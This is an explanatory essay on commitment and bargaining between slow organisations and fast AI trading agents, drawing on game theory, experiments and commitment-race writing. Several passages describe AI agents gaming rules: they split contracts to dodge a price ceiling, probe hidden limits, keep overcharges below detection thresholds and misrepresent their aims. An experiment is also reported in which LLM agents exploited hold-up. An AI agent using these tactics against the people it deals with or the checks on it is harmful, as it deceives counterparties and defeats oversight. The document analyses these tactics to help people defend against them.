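The deposit is worth 60 to whoever would receive it, but getting out of the commitment may cost much less. Suppose the agent refuses 150. A minute later, it proposes a price of 190 and offers to pay the bank 5 to release the deposit. Compared with having no contract, the office would gain 10, the bank 5 and the agent 85.

The bank has little reason to refuse. While the deposit stands, the office won't pay more than 150, so the bank will never collect the 60. Revoking the commitment therefore costs the office only the 5 it takes to buy the bank's consent, and an agent that can foresee this has no reason to accept 150.

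This problem is called renegotiation, and speed makes it worse. After a refusal, both sides can gain by reopening talks, and a fast party can make everyone a new proposal before the slow party has met to discuss the old one. The office can protect itself by choosing a holder with no power to release the money, or several holders who must all agree. A slow holder also helps. If the bank takes three weeks to approve a release and the contract lapses in two, the money would come too late to help the agent.

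*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the right to reopen a price matters to AI agents. The experiment studied the hold-up problem, in which one party spends money that pays off only in its dealings with another, and the other party then exploits this to set a poor price. A seller that expects this won't spend the money.

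In the experiment, the seller could adapt a piece of equipment for one buyer at a cost of $8,000. This raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else had any use for it. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play 1,440 games under five sets of rules. They compared the results with an earlier laboratory experiment in which Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had people play under four of those sets of rules.

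| What happens after the seller decides | Human sellers who adapted | AI sellers who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Buyer names a price after hearing of a non-binding $15,000 reference price | Not tested | 0% |
| Sale takes place automatically at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer a new price | 67.2% | 0% |

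An option to buy at $15,000 protects the seller if it is the buyer's only chance to get the equipment. The buyer will use the option only after the equipment has been adapted and is worth $22,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and name a new price, the protection should disappear. Some protection remained among people, perhaps because the written price affected what they felt entitled to, but none remained between the AI agents.

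Yao and colleagues also asked the buying agents what they would offer for equipment that the seller had already adapted. No offer exceeded $1,000 for equipment worth $22,000. The sellers' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit. The presence of an option alone did not lead sellers to adapt. When the researchers changed the figures so that the buyer would use the option even without adaptation, none of the 48 sellers adapted.

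The experiment covered only two models playing one-off games with every payoff stated. The game's rules also enforced the ban on renegotiation, so the results show what such a ban achieves but not whether two companies could enforce one. Still, a slow party shouldn't expect a trading agent to respect an agreed price out of a sense of fairness.

The buyer also needs a reason to accept the ban. At an option price of $15,000, it earns $7,000, less than the $9,000 to $10,000 it earns under the renegotiable option, where it gets unadapted equipment almost free. At an option price of $11,000, the seller would still adapt, the buyer would earn $11,000, and the seller would earn $3,000. Both would earn more than under the renegotiable option.

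### Governments that refuse to pay ransom

Some governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, announce that they won't pay ransoms to terrorists. Kidnappers can force a decision within days, and a government that debates each case will feel strong pressure to pay. By deciding in advance to refuse, these governments aim to make kidnapping unprofitable.

Payments seem to encourage kidnapping. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler compared groups of countries by how often they gave in. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations increased kidnappings by 64% to 87% between 2001 and 2013.

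It is less clear that announcing a refusal to pay ransom protects a country's own citizens. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman found in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) that kidnappers did not take a disproportionate number of hostages from countries that paid. Jihadist groups released about 80% of their hostages from the European Union but only about 25% of their American hostages. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, also found little convincing evidence in 2018 that the American policy deters kidnappings.

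These findings are compatible if kidnappers often don't know a victim's nationality until after the kidnapping. Suppose a group is equally likely to seize a citizen of any of ten countries that pay the same ransom. If one of them stops paying, the group's average ransom falls by only 10%. This small deterrent effect protects citizens of all ten countries, but only hostages from the country that refuses are harmed by the refusal.

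Kidnappers also have reasons to doubt the announcements. Governments that pay usually deny it, so a kidnapper can't easily tell a real refusal from a false one. A policy may also bind only the government. In 2015, the American government kept its no-concessions policy but indicated that it would not prosecute families who paid. A kidnapper could believe the government's refusal and still expect money from the family.

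The United Kingdom has proposed a more binding commitment against ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. In July 2025, after a public consultation, the government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Other businesses would have to tell the government before they paid. The plan required new legislation.

A legal ban on ransom payments is easy to see, and it takes the decision away from a hospital manager facing a deadline of a few hours. Any power to grant exemptions weakens it, because if ministers can approve a payment to save lives, attackers have a reason to choose victims whose failure would put lives at risk. A ban would also do little against attacks that spread automatically, since the attackers don't choose those victims by their willingness to pay.

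### Comparing ways to commit

| Device | What an outsider can check | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the other side | Both sides hold a copy | Agreement between the two sides |
| Contract with others | A signed copy | Damages, or the consent of everyone it protects |
| Deposit | A certificate from the holder | Loss of the deposit, or a fee for its release |
| Law | The published text and any exemptions | A new law or an exemption |
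| Published code | The code, and proof that this version is running | One update if the owner kept that power, otherwise often impossible |
| Delegation | The delegate's mandate | A new mandate, often within a day |

A contract between the office and the seller is easy to check but gives little protection after a refusal, when both may want to change it. Courts generally let parties amend their contracts by agreement, even if a clause says they can't.

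A contract with other suppliers is more robust. Suppose the office has 59 similar suppliers and promises to pay them all any higher price it gives a new one. Each unit the office concedes to the agent then costs it another 59, which is the amount it needed to offset its slow replies. To undo the promise, the agent would have to persuade 59 companies to release the office from it, and some would probably hold out for a large payment.

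Published code can be the easiest commitment device to check and the hardest to undo. A program on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, can hold the deposit and release it only on fixed conditions. The agent can read the program and see the money in it. But the program can't detect a payment that the office makes through an ordinary bank account, so someone has to report the true price. If the owner can replace the code, the published version shows only how the program worked when it was published.

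Delegation is the weakest of these unless a deposit backs it, because the office can always write a new mandate. A law is much harder to reverse, but a private buyer can't pass one. For a single contract of this size, a deposit with a signed certificate is probably enough, provided the bank can't release it until the contract lapses.

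## When the faster party commits first

The office's deposit holds the price at 150 only if the agent is still free to choose when it reads the certificate. But sellers can lodge deposits too, and if the agent has already bound itself to accept nothing below 180, no price suits both sides and they lose a contract worth 100 to them together. The fourth of the six conditions is therefore that the other side has not bound itself first. An agent that replies within a minute looks likely to commit before the office does.

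### What counts as first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how a race to commit first arises between agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how they came to face the choice. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, because giving in is the better option once the threat exists. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

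The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo points out that who commits "first" depends on what each party has learned about the other when it makes its choice, not on the clock. Suppose the office lodges its deposit in January, and in March the seller, which has heard nothing about it, programs its agent never to accept less than 180. When they meet in June, the office gains nothing from its two-month lead, because each side bound itself without knowing of the other's commitment, like two drivers in a game of chicken throwing out their steering wheels at once. If the seller had read the certificate a minute before programming the agent, the office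 would have been first.

A slow party can therefore gain an advantage by committing before talks start, but only if it also tells the other side. It can spend months on its terms, bind itself to them, and print the certificate in the invitation to bid, where every seller will see it before setting a minimum price. It is in a much worse position once talks have started, because the seller's agent can read a request, work out a demand and sign a commitment to it in the hour that the buyer's office needs for one reply.

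The agent also loses less by hurrying. Kokotajlo mainly worries that a race pushes the parties to commit before they have thought enough. They would do better as a group if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. An agent that calculates sixty times as fast as the office can do the office's forty-hour week of analysis in forty minutes, so it can commit earlier than the office and after more thought.

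Kokotajlo calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and he accepts that concern for reputation outweighs these incentives in most everyday dealings, since people who hand over their lunch money invite more bullying. He expects the problem to be worse for advanced AI, which could make an irreversible commitment by changing its own code, prove that it had, and perhaps be too powerful to punish. A seller's agent that deals with many buyers is closer to the everyday dealings.

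### One demand each

Suppose the office and the agent can each commit to demanding 80 of the surplus of 100, or stay flexible. If one demands 80 and the other is flexible, the flexible party accepts the remaining 20. If both stay flexible, they haggle, and the difference in reply times gives the office 1.6 and the agent 98.4. Each cell lists the office's gain first.

| | Agent demands 80 | Agent stays flexible |
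|---|---|---|
| Office demands 80 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| Office stays flexible | 20, 80 | 1.6, 98.4 |

This is a small version of the demand game, which the mathematician John Nash analysed in 1953. In his game, both sides state a demand at the same time. Each side gets what it asked for if the two demands together fit within the surplus, and both get nothing if they don't.

If neither side knows the other's choice, the agent should stay flexible whatever it expects the office to do. Flexibility earns it 20 instead of 0 against a firm office and, because it haggles so well, 98.4 instead of 80 against a flexible one. The office can work out that the agent will stay flexible, so it demands 80 and gets it.

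If the agent can bind itself before the office chooses, the result reverses: the agent demands 80 and the office accepts 20. The office gets 20 only because the example fixes the demand at 80. An agent free to choose its own figure would demand nearly everything.

When both sides choose at once, the office's advantage depends on a large gap in speed. The agent prefers flexibility in every case only if haggling gives it more than 80, which under the reply-time formula requires the office to be more than four times slower than the agent. With a smaller gap, the agent also does better by making a firm demand if it expects the office to stay flexible, so both sides may make firm demands that are incompatible.

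With equal speeds, two flexible sides get 50 each. There are two equilibria in which one side demands 80 and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines who does which. In the only equilibrium that treats the sides alike, each demands 80 with probability p, chosen so that the other gains equally from both options:

80(1 − p) = 20p + 50(1 − p)

In the solution, each side makes the demand with probability p = 0.6. Both make it at once 36% of the time, and the talks then fail. Each side's expected payoff is 32, compared with the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

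### Looking before signing

The office must decide whether to find out if the agent is already bound. If it asks openly, the agent may take the question as a warning and bind itself before the office finishes its paperwork, leaving the office with 20. If the office lodges its deposit without asking, it gets 80 unless the agent is already bound, in which case it gets nothing. Not asking is better if the chance that the agent is already bound is below 75%.

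The office can do better than either option by preparing the deposit in advance so that only a signature is missing. It then checks whether the agent is already committed, and signs at once if not. If there is a 30% chance that the agent is already committed, the office's expected payoff is 20 if it asks openly, 56 if it commits without checking, and 62 if it checks with the papers ready.

### What people do when both can commit

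*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment on a situation much like the one facing the office and the agent. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. As in any ultimatum game, the proposer is in theory by far the stronger side. In one version, both could first bind themselves to a minimum share without knowing the other's choice.

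The proposer gains nothing by committing in this game, because it can wait, see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. The responder should therefore claim 10 of the 12 euros, just as the office should demand 80.

In practice, both sides committed to about half the money. Responders claimed much less than theory predicted, and proposers committed even though doing so could not help them. Because these commitments were compatible, almost all talks in the later rounds succeeded. Players in an ordinary ultimatum game, where nobody could commit, kept losing money when responders refused offers.

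People may also pay less attention to the order of commitments than the race argument assumes. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum share and a penalty for abandoning it. Responders who learned of the proposer's commitment before choosing made commitments no different from those of responders who didn't. A human buyer might therefore not give way to an agent that commits first.

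An equal split works as a meeting point only if both sides see it as the obvious one. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments from around 1980 in which Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could exchange messages and offers until a deadline.

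Between 8% and 33% of these talks failed, depending on what the players knew. Failures were especially common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness. Splitting the tickets equally gives each player 50, but splitting the expected winnings equally gives 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize, because an 80% chance of $5 is worth as much as a 20% chance of $20. If one player holds out for 80 and the other for 50, they can't agree.

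Roth suggested that players in effect randomised between the two standards, as both sides do in the equilibrium with p = 0.6. The predicted failure rates were close to those he observed, but a later, more comprehensive experiment produced evidence against this explanation.

Kokotajlo imagines the same kind of clash between two very capable AI systems. Each commits early to punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they use different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into a war.

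### Commitments that may fail

The demand game treats a commitment as unbreakable. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) studies attempts to commit that may not hold. Both sides choose their demands at the same time. Each then learns its own revocation cost and, if the demands clash, decides whether to back down. Crawford found, according to Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011), that the sides can usually reach agreement with certainty when high costs are likely, but that every equilibrium includes some risk of failure when high costs are unlikely enough.

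Weaker commitments lead to more failures, which may seem odd. Dutta reproduces the result in a simpler version, where the revocation cost is either zero or too high to pay. Suppose each side has a 40% chance of being stuck with its demand, and the agent demands 50. The office could also demand 50 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 75 instead, there are four possible outcomes.

| Who is stuck | Probability | Office's gain |
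|---|---|---|
| Both | 16% | 0 |
| Office only | 24% | 75 |
| Agent only | 24% | 50 |
| Neither | 36% | 62.5 |

If neither is stuck, both back down, and each gets what the other offered plus half the remainder. The office averages 52.5, so it gains by making the aggressive demand. The agent can reason the same way. In one equilibrium, both demand 70, the talks fail 16% of the time, and each side averages 42. Dutta proves that some risk of failure is unavoidable in this version whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half.

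The risk of failed talks can disappear if revocation costs vary continuously between zero and a high value. A larger demand then strengthens the opponent's commitment, because the opponent has less to gain by backing down. An office that demands 80 leaves the agent only 20, so even a modest penalty for conceding could keep the agent from accepting. Dutta shows that talks never fail in equilibrium if both sides face the same uncertain cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A slow party that fears a collision therefore has some reason to moderate its demand.

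Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a much more pessimistic result in 2008. In their model, attempting to commit reduces a side's payoff only slightly and succeeds with probability q. A side whose attempt fails must accept the other side's demand if the other's attempt succeeded. If success is uncertain, both sides demand the whole surplus, and the talks fail with probability q².

Suppose each side's attempt to commit has a 70% chance of success (q), and the two sides would otherwise split the surplus equally. If the agent demands everything, the office gets an average of 15% of the surplus by staying flexible. It gets an average of 25.5% by demanding everything too, because there is a 21% chance that only its own attempt succeeds. Both sides therefore try to commit, and 49% of the time both succeed and they lose the contract.

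The agent would join this contest even if it haggled well enough to get 98.4 whenever neither side was bound. Against an office that demands everything, it would then average 29.5 by staying flexible and 29.9 by making the same demand. It would stay flexible only if the attempt itself took more than about 0.34 off its payoff.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this mutual aggression arises when the sides can try to commit only before the talks start. Dutta questions the assumption that a failed commitment forces a party to give way. A negotiator whose penalty turns out to be small can concede, but can also hold out if the other side looks ready to concede first.

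A later model, in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), lets commitments lapse at random while the talks continue. Both sides start with incompatible demands and agree only when one commitment lapses. Two long-lasting deposits could therefore harm both sides more through delay than two short ones. The terms are also more equal when commitments lapse faster.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

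In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's model from 2000, both sides can build a reputation for firmness, as the office could among its sellers. Each side may be a stubborn type that never accepts less than its demand, or an ordinary party imitating one.

Suppose both sides demand 80 of 100, and each day of delay reduces the value of any agreement by 3%. A party that concedes gets 20, so it loses 0.6 by waiting another day before conceding. It gains 60 if the other side concedes first. Waiting and conceding are then equally good if the other side has a 1% chance of conceding each day.

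As the days pass without a concession, each side looks more likely to be stubborn. If the office starts with a 5% chance of being stubborn, the agent becomes certain that it is after about 300 days. If the agent starts at 1%, the office needs about 460 days. In equilibrium both must reach certainty on the same day, so the agent makes up the difference by conceding at the start with probability 80%. An ordinary office then expects a payoff of 68 and an ordinary agent expects 20. If both start at 5%, neither concedes at the start and each expects only 20, because most of the surplus disappears while they wait.

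This calculation doesn't include the speed of reply. Abreu and Gul prove that once both sides can make offers frequently, the rules about who can make an offer and when no longer matter. An hour is short compared with a stand-off that lasts months, so the office loses little by replying in an hour instead of a minute. The outcome depends on how stubborn each side seems and how much it loses by waiting. This helps a slow party, provided its opponent is not more widely known for refusing to budge.

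### A fast firm with a reaction rule

A fast party can also bind itself to a rule that depends on what the slow party does, which can be worth more than simply committing first. Brown and MacKay study this in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, using the price competition in which two firms each charge 1 and earn 0.75 if they choose simultaneously. In their model, one firm's software reacts to its rival's price within a period, while the rival can't change its price until the next period. The faster firm can also leave its software unchanged for many periods.

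Speed alone would earn the fast firm the follower's 0.82, and commitment alone the leader's 0.76. With instant reactions and a lasting commitment, it can program the following rule:

- If the slow firm charges 2.15, charge 1.93.
- If the slow firm charges any other price p, charge (2 + p)/3, which is the best response to p.

The slow firm earns 0.76 at a price of 2.15. If it chooses any other price, the software immediately undercuts it, and the slow firm can earn at most 0.76, by charging the leader's price of 1.14. It therefore has no reason to depart from 2.15. The fast firm earns 1.21, more than the 1 that each would earn if they colluded to maximise joint profit.

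Without the commitment, the fast firm would want to break its own rule. Once the slow firm is charging 2.15, the fast firm would earn more in that period by cutting its price below 1.93. A slow firm that expected this would not charge 2.15.

The faster party doesn't have to react instantly to benefit. Brown and MacKay measure its speed advantage as the fraction of each period left after the fast firm reacts. Against a rival that updates every hour, a firm that updates every 15 minutes has an advantage of 0.75, and one that updates every minute has an advantage of about 0.98. With full commitment, the fast firm in their example earns more than its share of collusive profits once this figure exceeds roughly 0.5.

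The slow firm may not need to know about the rule to respond to it. In an extension of the model, the slow firm sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price little by little. Whenever it tries a lower price, the fast firm lowers its price too, so the cut seems to attract few customers. The slow firm gradually raises its price, as if its customers had become less sensitive to price.

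Brown and MacKay's slow firm considers only the current period's profit, which rules out a threat it could otherwise make. It could commit to charging 1.14 unless the fast firm's rule matches a price of 2. Carrying out the threat would cost it nothing, because it earns 0.76 whether it charges 1.14 or 2.15. The fast firm would then earn 0.82 if it kept its old rule and 1 if it matched the price of 2, so its best response is to match, which also raises the slow firm's profit to 1.

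This reply can work even after the fast firm has committed. The slow firm loses nothing by charging 1.14 while it waits for the fast firm to revise its software, but the fast firm loses 0.39 in every period. A fast firm that foresaw this might offer slightly more than 0.76, so that the slow firm would lose something by refusing. The fast firm would also have to believe that the slow firm would keep refusing.

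The two firms' customers lose either way. Under the original rule, they pay about twice the competitive price and buy 0.98 units in total instead of 1.5. With both prices at 2, they buy 1 unit. Brown and MacKay find that coercion can hurt consumers more than collusion does. The slow firm's counter-threat mainly moves profit from one seller to the other. An agreement to charge 2 would be price-fixing, which is illegal in most countries.

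### Competing to be slower

Since the slower of two learning parties ends up leading, a party can also try to lead by updating less often. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both parties prefer to lead and can choose how often to update, each may keep slowing down. They suggest that this could prevent any interaction.

Delay can reduce the payoffs too slowly to end the contest. In the office's case, suppose the leader gets 80 and the follower gets 20. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 80 received almost fourteen years from now is worth as much as 20 today. Either side would rather wait for years than agree to follow, if it expected the other to give way eventually. A contract that lapses in two weeks would expire before either side gave way.

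A naturally slow party has some advantage here. The agent can see that the office needs approval from three managers, but the office has little reason to believe an agent that claims to need a week. To be convincing, the agent would need an outside restriction, such as code that visibly prevents it from changing its offer before Friday. The agent could also wait for the office to act and then respond within a minute, which would make it the follower again.

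The parties don't compete to commit first in games where both prefer the same leader. In price competition, each firm would rather follow, so both might try to update their prices more often.

### Refusing to listen

The office could refuse all messages until it has lodged its deposit, so that an agent announcing a minimum of 180 gains nothing by speaking first. If the agent knows that the office isn't listening, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously, and the agent does better to stay flexible. If it doesn't know, it may bind itself anyway, and then both sides lose the contract. The office therefore has to make its refusal to listen as visible as the deposit. It also misses useful information, such as news that the seller's cost has risen to 160.

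*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, relies on a similar idea. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) Its author argues that the only real deadline is the moment a party looks at the other's commitment, so two intelligent parties can take all the time they need to choose compatible demands before either looks.

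The post allows for small mistakes. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie and commits to leave the other no more than 49%. Each also commits to destroy a further 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's penalty increases the other's, but they converge, leaving each side with 47%. Because their claims overlap only slightly, the two sides together lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

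The same rule becomes very harsh when the demands are further apart. If each side claims 60%, both end up with 20%. If each claims about 67% or more, nothing is left, so two demands of 80% would end as badly as in the original demand game. The rule also works only if each side can reduce the other's gains, which a buying office may not be able to do.

The author soon had doubts about the solution, and on April 13 put its chance of working at 75%, because a party might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A party could make an exception and give way to any opponent that had committed without knowing about the exception, which seems harmless because the exception can't encourage opponents that don't know about it. But if parties make such exceptions, an opponent that blindly commits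 to a large demand wins, and the race to commit first returns. The author still thought the scheme could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal is a shared register on which every commitment stays provisional for a fixed time, say three days. The agent posts its demand for 80 at 9:01 on Monday, and the office posts its own at 10:00 without having seen the agent's. Both can notice the clash and withdraw before their commitments become binding.

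Each side submits its final decision in sealed form before its own deadline. Only the side that posted later can make its decision depend on the other's. The office can therefore decide to withdraw if the agent stands firm, which gets it 20, and to stand firm if the agent withdraws, which gets it 80. It no longer risks getting nothing.

The delay prevents the collision, but the agent still gains from posting 59 minutes earlier. A register could correct this by treating all commitments posted on the same day as simultaneous. In the office's case, the agent would then do best to stay flexible, and the office would get 80. A seller that understood this would have good reason not to use the register.

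The main difficulty with the proposal is getting everyone to use it, because either side can sign a binding contract elsewhere. The sealed decisions are also hard to protect. If a side could prove early that it would not withdraw, its commitment would be binding before the three days were over. A trusted go-between that vouched for the sealed decision might be enough to prove this.

### Refusing some of the time

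The office can also make it unprofitable for the agent to commit first. Suppose the office considers 50 a fair share for the agent, and the agent has bound itself to demanding 80. If the office committed to accepting such demands with a probability of 60% and otherwise walking away, the agent would average 48 from its demand and would do better to ask for 50. Mixed commitments like this one also help a leader, but here the office uses one to avoid becoming a follower.

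If the agent has heard of this policy before it chooses, the office rarely has to walk away. If the agent has already bound itself, the policy lowers the office's average from 20 to 12. The agent may also have adopted its own policy of never compromising, for the same reason the office did, and then neither policy influences the other.

### Making a collision less costly

Another approach is to limit the damage if two firm demands clash. Suppose the office and the agent are equally fast and agree beforehand that if both demand 80, an arbitrator will give each 30 and the rest will go to fees. If each side still makes that demand 60% of the time, its average gain rises from 32 to 42.8.

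But both sides probably won't behave as before. Against a firm opponent, demanding 80 now earns 30, up from 0, while being flexible earns 20. Against a flexible opponent, demanding 80 still earns 80, while being flexible earns 50. Both sides therefore always demand 80 and get 30 each, slightly less than the 32 they expected when a clash left them with 0.

An office sixty times slower than the agent would lose much more. Without the arbitrator, it gets 80 because the agent yields to avoid a collision. With the arbitrator available, the agent also demands 80, and the office gets 30.

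Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this problem in 2021 with safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. They call it safe if it holds however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The parties negotiate through delegates and instruct them to bargain as if a clash would still leave both sides with nothing. The delegates then make the same demands as before, but if those demands clash, the parties go to the arbitrator instead of losing the contract.

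This works better with software than with people, because a company can give its agent false stakes and let the other side inspect the instructions. A human negotiator who knows about the arbitrator can't easily act as if there were none. Each side also has to trust that the other's agent follows its instructions, since an agent that secretly took the arbitrator into account would demand 80 more often.

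The two sides still have to agree on the replacement before they clash. If they disagree about how to divide the arbitrator's award, each has a reason to commit first to the division it prefers. A fast agent could bind itself to an award of 50 for the seller and 10 for the office before the office had met to discuss arbitration.

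## How an adaptive opponent exploits a known rule

An agent that knows the office is already bound can accept the office's terms or look for a way around them. The fifth condition is that accepting pays the agent more. The agent could get around the ceiling of 150 by splitting the contract into two purchases of 95 each, for a total of 190. The office would gain 10 by agreeing to both and would keep its deposit, since neither price exceeds 150. The office should have made the deposit terms cover the total it pays the seller for the work.

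The agent exploits a fixed rule when it gains from knowing the rule in a way the rule's author did not intend. In the examples below, the seller's cost and the office's needs stay the same, so any loss comes from what the agent knows or can find out about the office's rules.

### Probing for a hidden limit

Suppose the office gives its software delegate a secret price limit, a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and the delegate says yes to any price at or below it. If the answers aren't binding, the agent can ask about 500, then about 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Ten answers are enough to find the limit, because ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. That takes ten days if the office replies once a day, but only ten seconds if a delegate replies every second.

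If a yes closes the deal, the agent has to start with its highest demand and lower it until the other side accepts. Lowering it by 1 each time takes at most about 17 minutes against the delegate and almost three years against the office. Automation therefore removes a protection that slowness gave the office. In Rubinstein's model, the fast delegate that raised the office's share from 1.6 to 50 had no secret to lose, because both sides know everything relevant.

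Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) explain in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that a software agent that learns which offers its opponent accepts can search among them for the one it prefers. They also describe a tension between making such software predictable to its owner and keeping it unpredictable to its adversary.

The office can limit the number of offers or charge for them. Suppose its price limit is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000, the goods cost the seller nothing to supply, and the delegate takes the first price within that limit. An agent allowed three offers then does best by asking for 750, then 500, then 250.

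| Offers allowed | Seller's average gain | Office's average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 375 | 94 | 31 |
| 9 | 450 | 45 | 5 |
| Unlimited | About 500 | Less than 1 | 0 |
| Unlimited, at 10 per refusal | 411 | 89 | 0 |

A charge of 10 per refusal brings the office almost as much as a cap of three offers and loses hardly any deals. The agent no longer benefits from lowering its price in small steps, so it opens at about 864 and makes at most 13 offers. The charges account for 42 of the office's 89. But a seller with other customers may refuse to pay for making an offer, so a cap is probably easier to introduce. Either remedy has to apply to the selling company rather than to a single account, since software can open a new account in a moment.

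The office could also program the delegate to wait a day before each answer, but this would bring back the weakness in haggling that the delegate was meant to fix. The office doesn't need to protect a limit from probing if it wants the agent to know that limit, as with the ceiling of 150.

### Staying below the trigger

Suppose the office's payment system ignores overcharges of up to 10, so that rounding errors don't hold up invoices, and withholds anything larger. The agent can then add 9.9 to each of a hundred invoices and collect an extra 990. At one invoice a minute, this takes less than two hours.

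Schelling called this salami tactics, after the sausage, which is eaten slice by slice. In *Arms and Influence*, he illustrated it with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight. None of these steps seems large enough to justify punishment.

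A person who has to decide on each response is especially vulnerable, because an overcharge of 9.9 isn't worth an hour of anyone's time. Software can check small sums for almost nothing, but it needs an exact threshold, and an agent that knows the threshold can stay just below it.

A cumulative trigger adds up the small breaches. If the system reacts once the overcharges in a calendar quarter exceed 50, the agent can take 49.9 on the last day of March and another 49.9 on the first of April. A rolling total over the previous 90 days prevents this. It still lets the agent take about 200 a year, so the office should set the limit no higher than honest errors require.

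After the agent submits an invoice, the office can also draw a new threshold for it, uniformly between 0 and 20. An overcharge of x then exceeds the threshold with probability x/20. If the system only withholds the overcharge when this happens, the agent does best by adding 10 and gains 5 on average, compared with 9.9 under the fixed threshold.

Random thresholds also make fines effective. With a known threshold of 10, a fine of any size is useless against overcharges of 9.9. With the random threshold, the agent's average gain from an overcharge x, when the fine is F, is

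x·(1 − x/20) − F·x/20

A fine of 20 makes the expected gain from any overcharge negative. It also punishes some honest mistakes, since an accidental overcharge of 1 has a 5% chance of triggering the rule.

Keeping one fixed threshold secret works less well. The agent can add 1 to the first invoice, 2 to the second, and so on until the system reacts, and then keep later additions below that amount.

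### Setting off the rule on purpose

Some opponents want to trigger the response. Suppose the office suspends all orders from a seller after two invoices that don't match the contract. A rival supplier can forge two such invoices in the seller's name, and the office may then buy from the rival during the suspension. The seller might even provoke its own suspension. If it has promised the same machine time to two customers, a suspension by one releases it from a delivery it could not make, perhaps without paying damages.

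Accidental false alarms happen at some natural rate, but an opponent can choose how often to provoke a response. In the earlier example, a severe response that loses the office 100 each time was worth 5.0 a year when there were no false alarms, and a mild one that loses it 40 was worth 6.5. If an opponent provokes each response once a year, the severe one leaves the office with a net loss of 95 a year and the mild one with a net loss of 33.5.

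Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, because anyone who knows a username can lock that user out. According to OWASP, a software security non-profit, this was once possible on eBay. In the last minutes of an auction, a bidder could enter wrong passwords for the highest bidder's account until eBay locked it, then place a higher bid that the rival had no time to answer.

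The best remedy is to direct the response at whoever actually acted. A website can slow the computer sending wrong passwords instead of locking the account. The office can require a digital signature on every invoice, so a rival's forgeries don't count against anyone. It can also remove the benefit of getting suspended on purpose by stating in the contract that the seller still owes damages for missed deliveries.

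The less a response harms the office, the less damage an opponent can do by provoking it. The hold on unauthorised fees does little harm. If the seller overcharges to trigger it, the office keeps the disputed money and pays the rest of the invoice as usual. A person should confirm who sent the invoices before the office does anything as harmful to itself as a suspension.

### Pretending to have different aims

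A slow party that sets its terms by watching how the other side behaves gives that side a reason to misbehave, for example by refusing good offers this year to get a better price next year.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how this works with one guard and two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from an attack on a guarded target. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker sees these probabilities but not where the guard is on a given day.

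If the defender knows the attacker's gains, it guards A 75% of the time, and the attacker expects 0.75 from either target. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker then chooses A, and the defender can ensure this by guarding A very slightly less. The defender's average loss is 0.25.

If the defender has to learn the attacker's gains, the attacker can behave as if A were also worth only 1. The defender then divides the guard's time equally.

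| What the attacker appears to gain at A | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's true average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 (false) | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The lie doubles both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. It also makes the defender's observations worthless, because a defender that knew nothing about the attacker would choose the same equal division to limit its worst possible loss. Gan and colleagues prove that in every game of this type, at least one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to this worst-case strategy.

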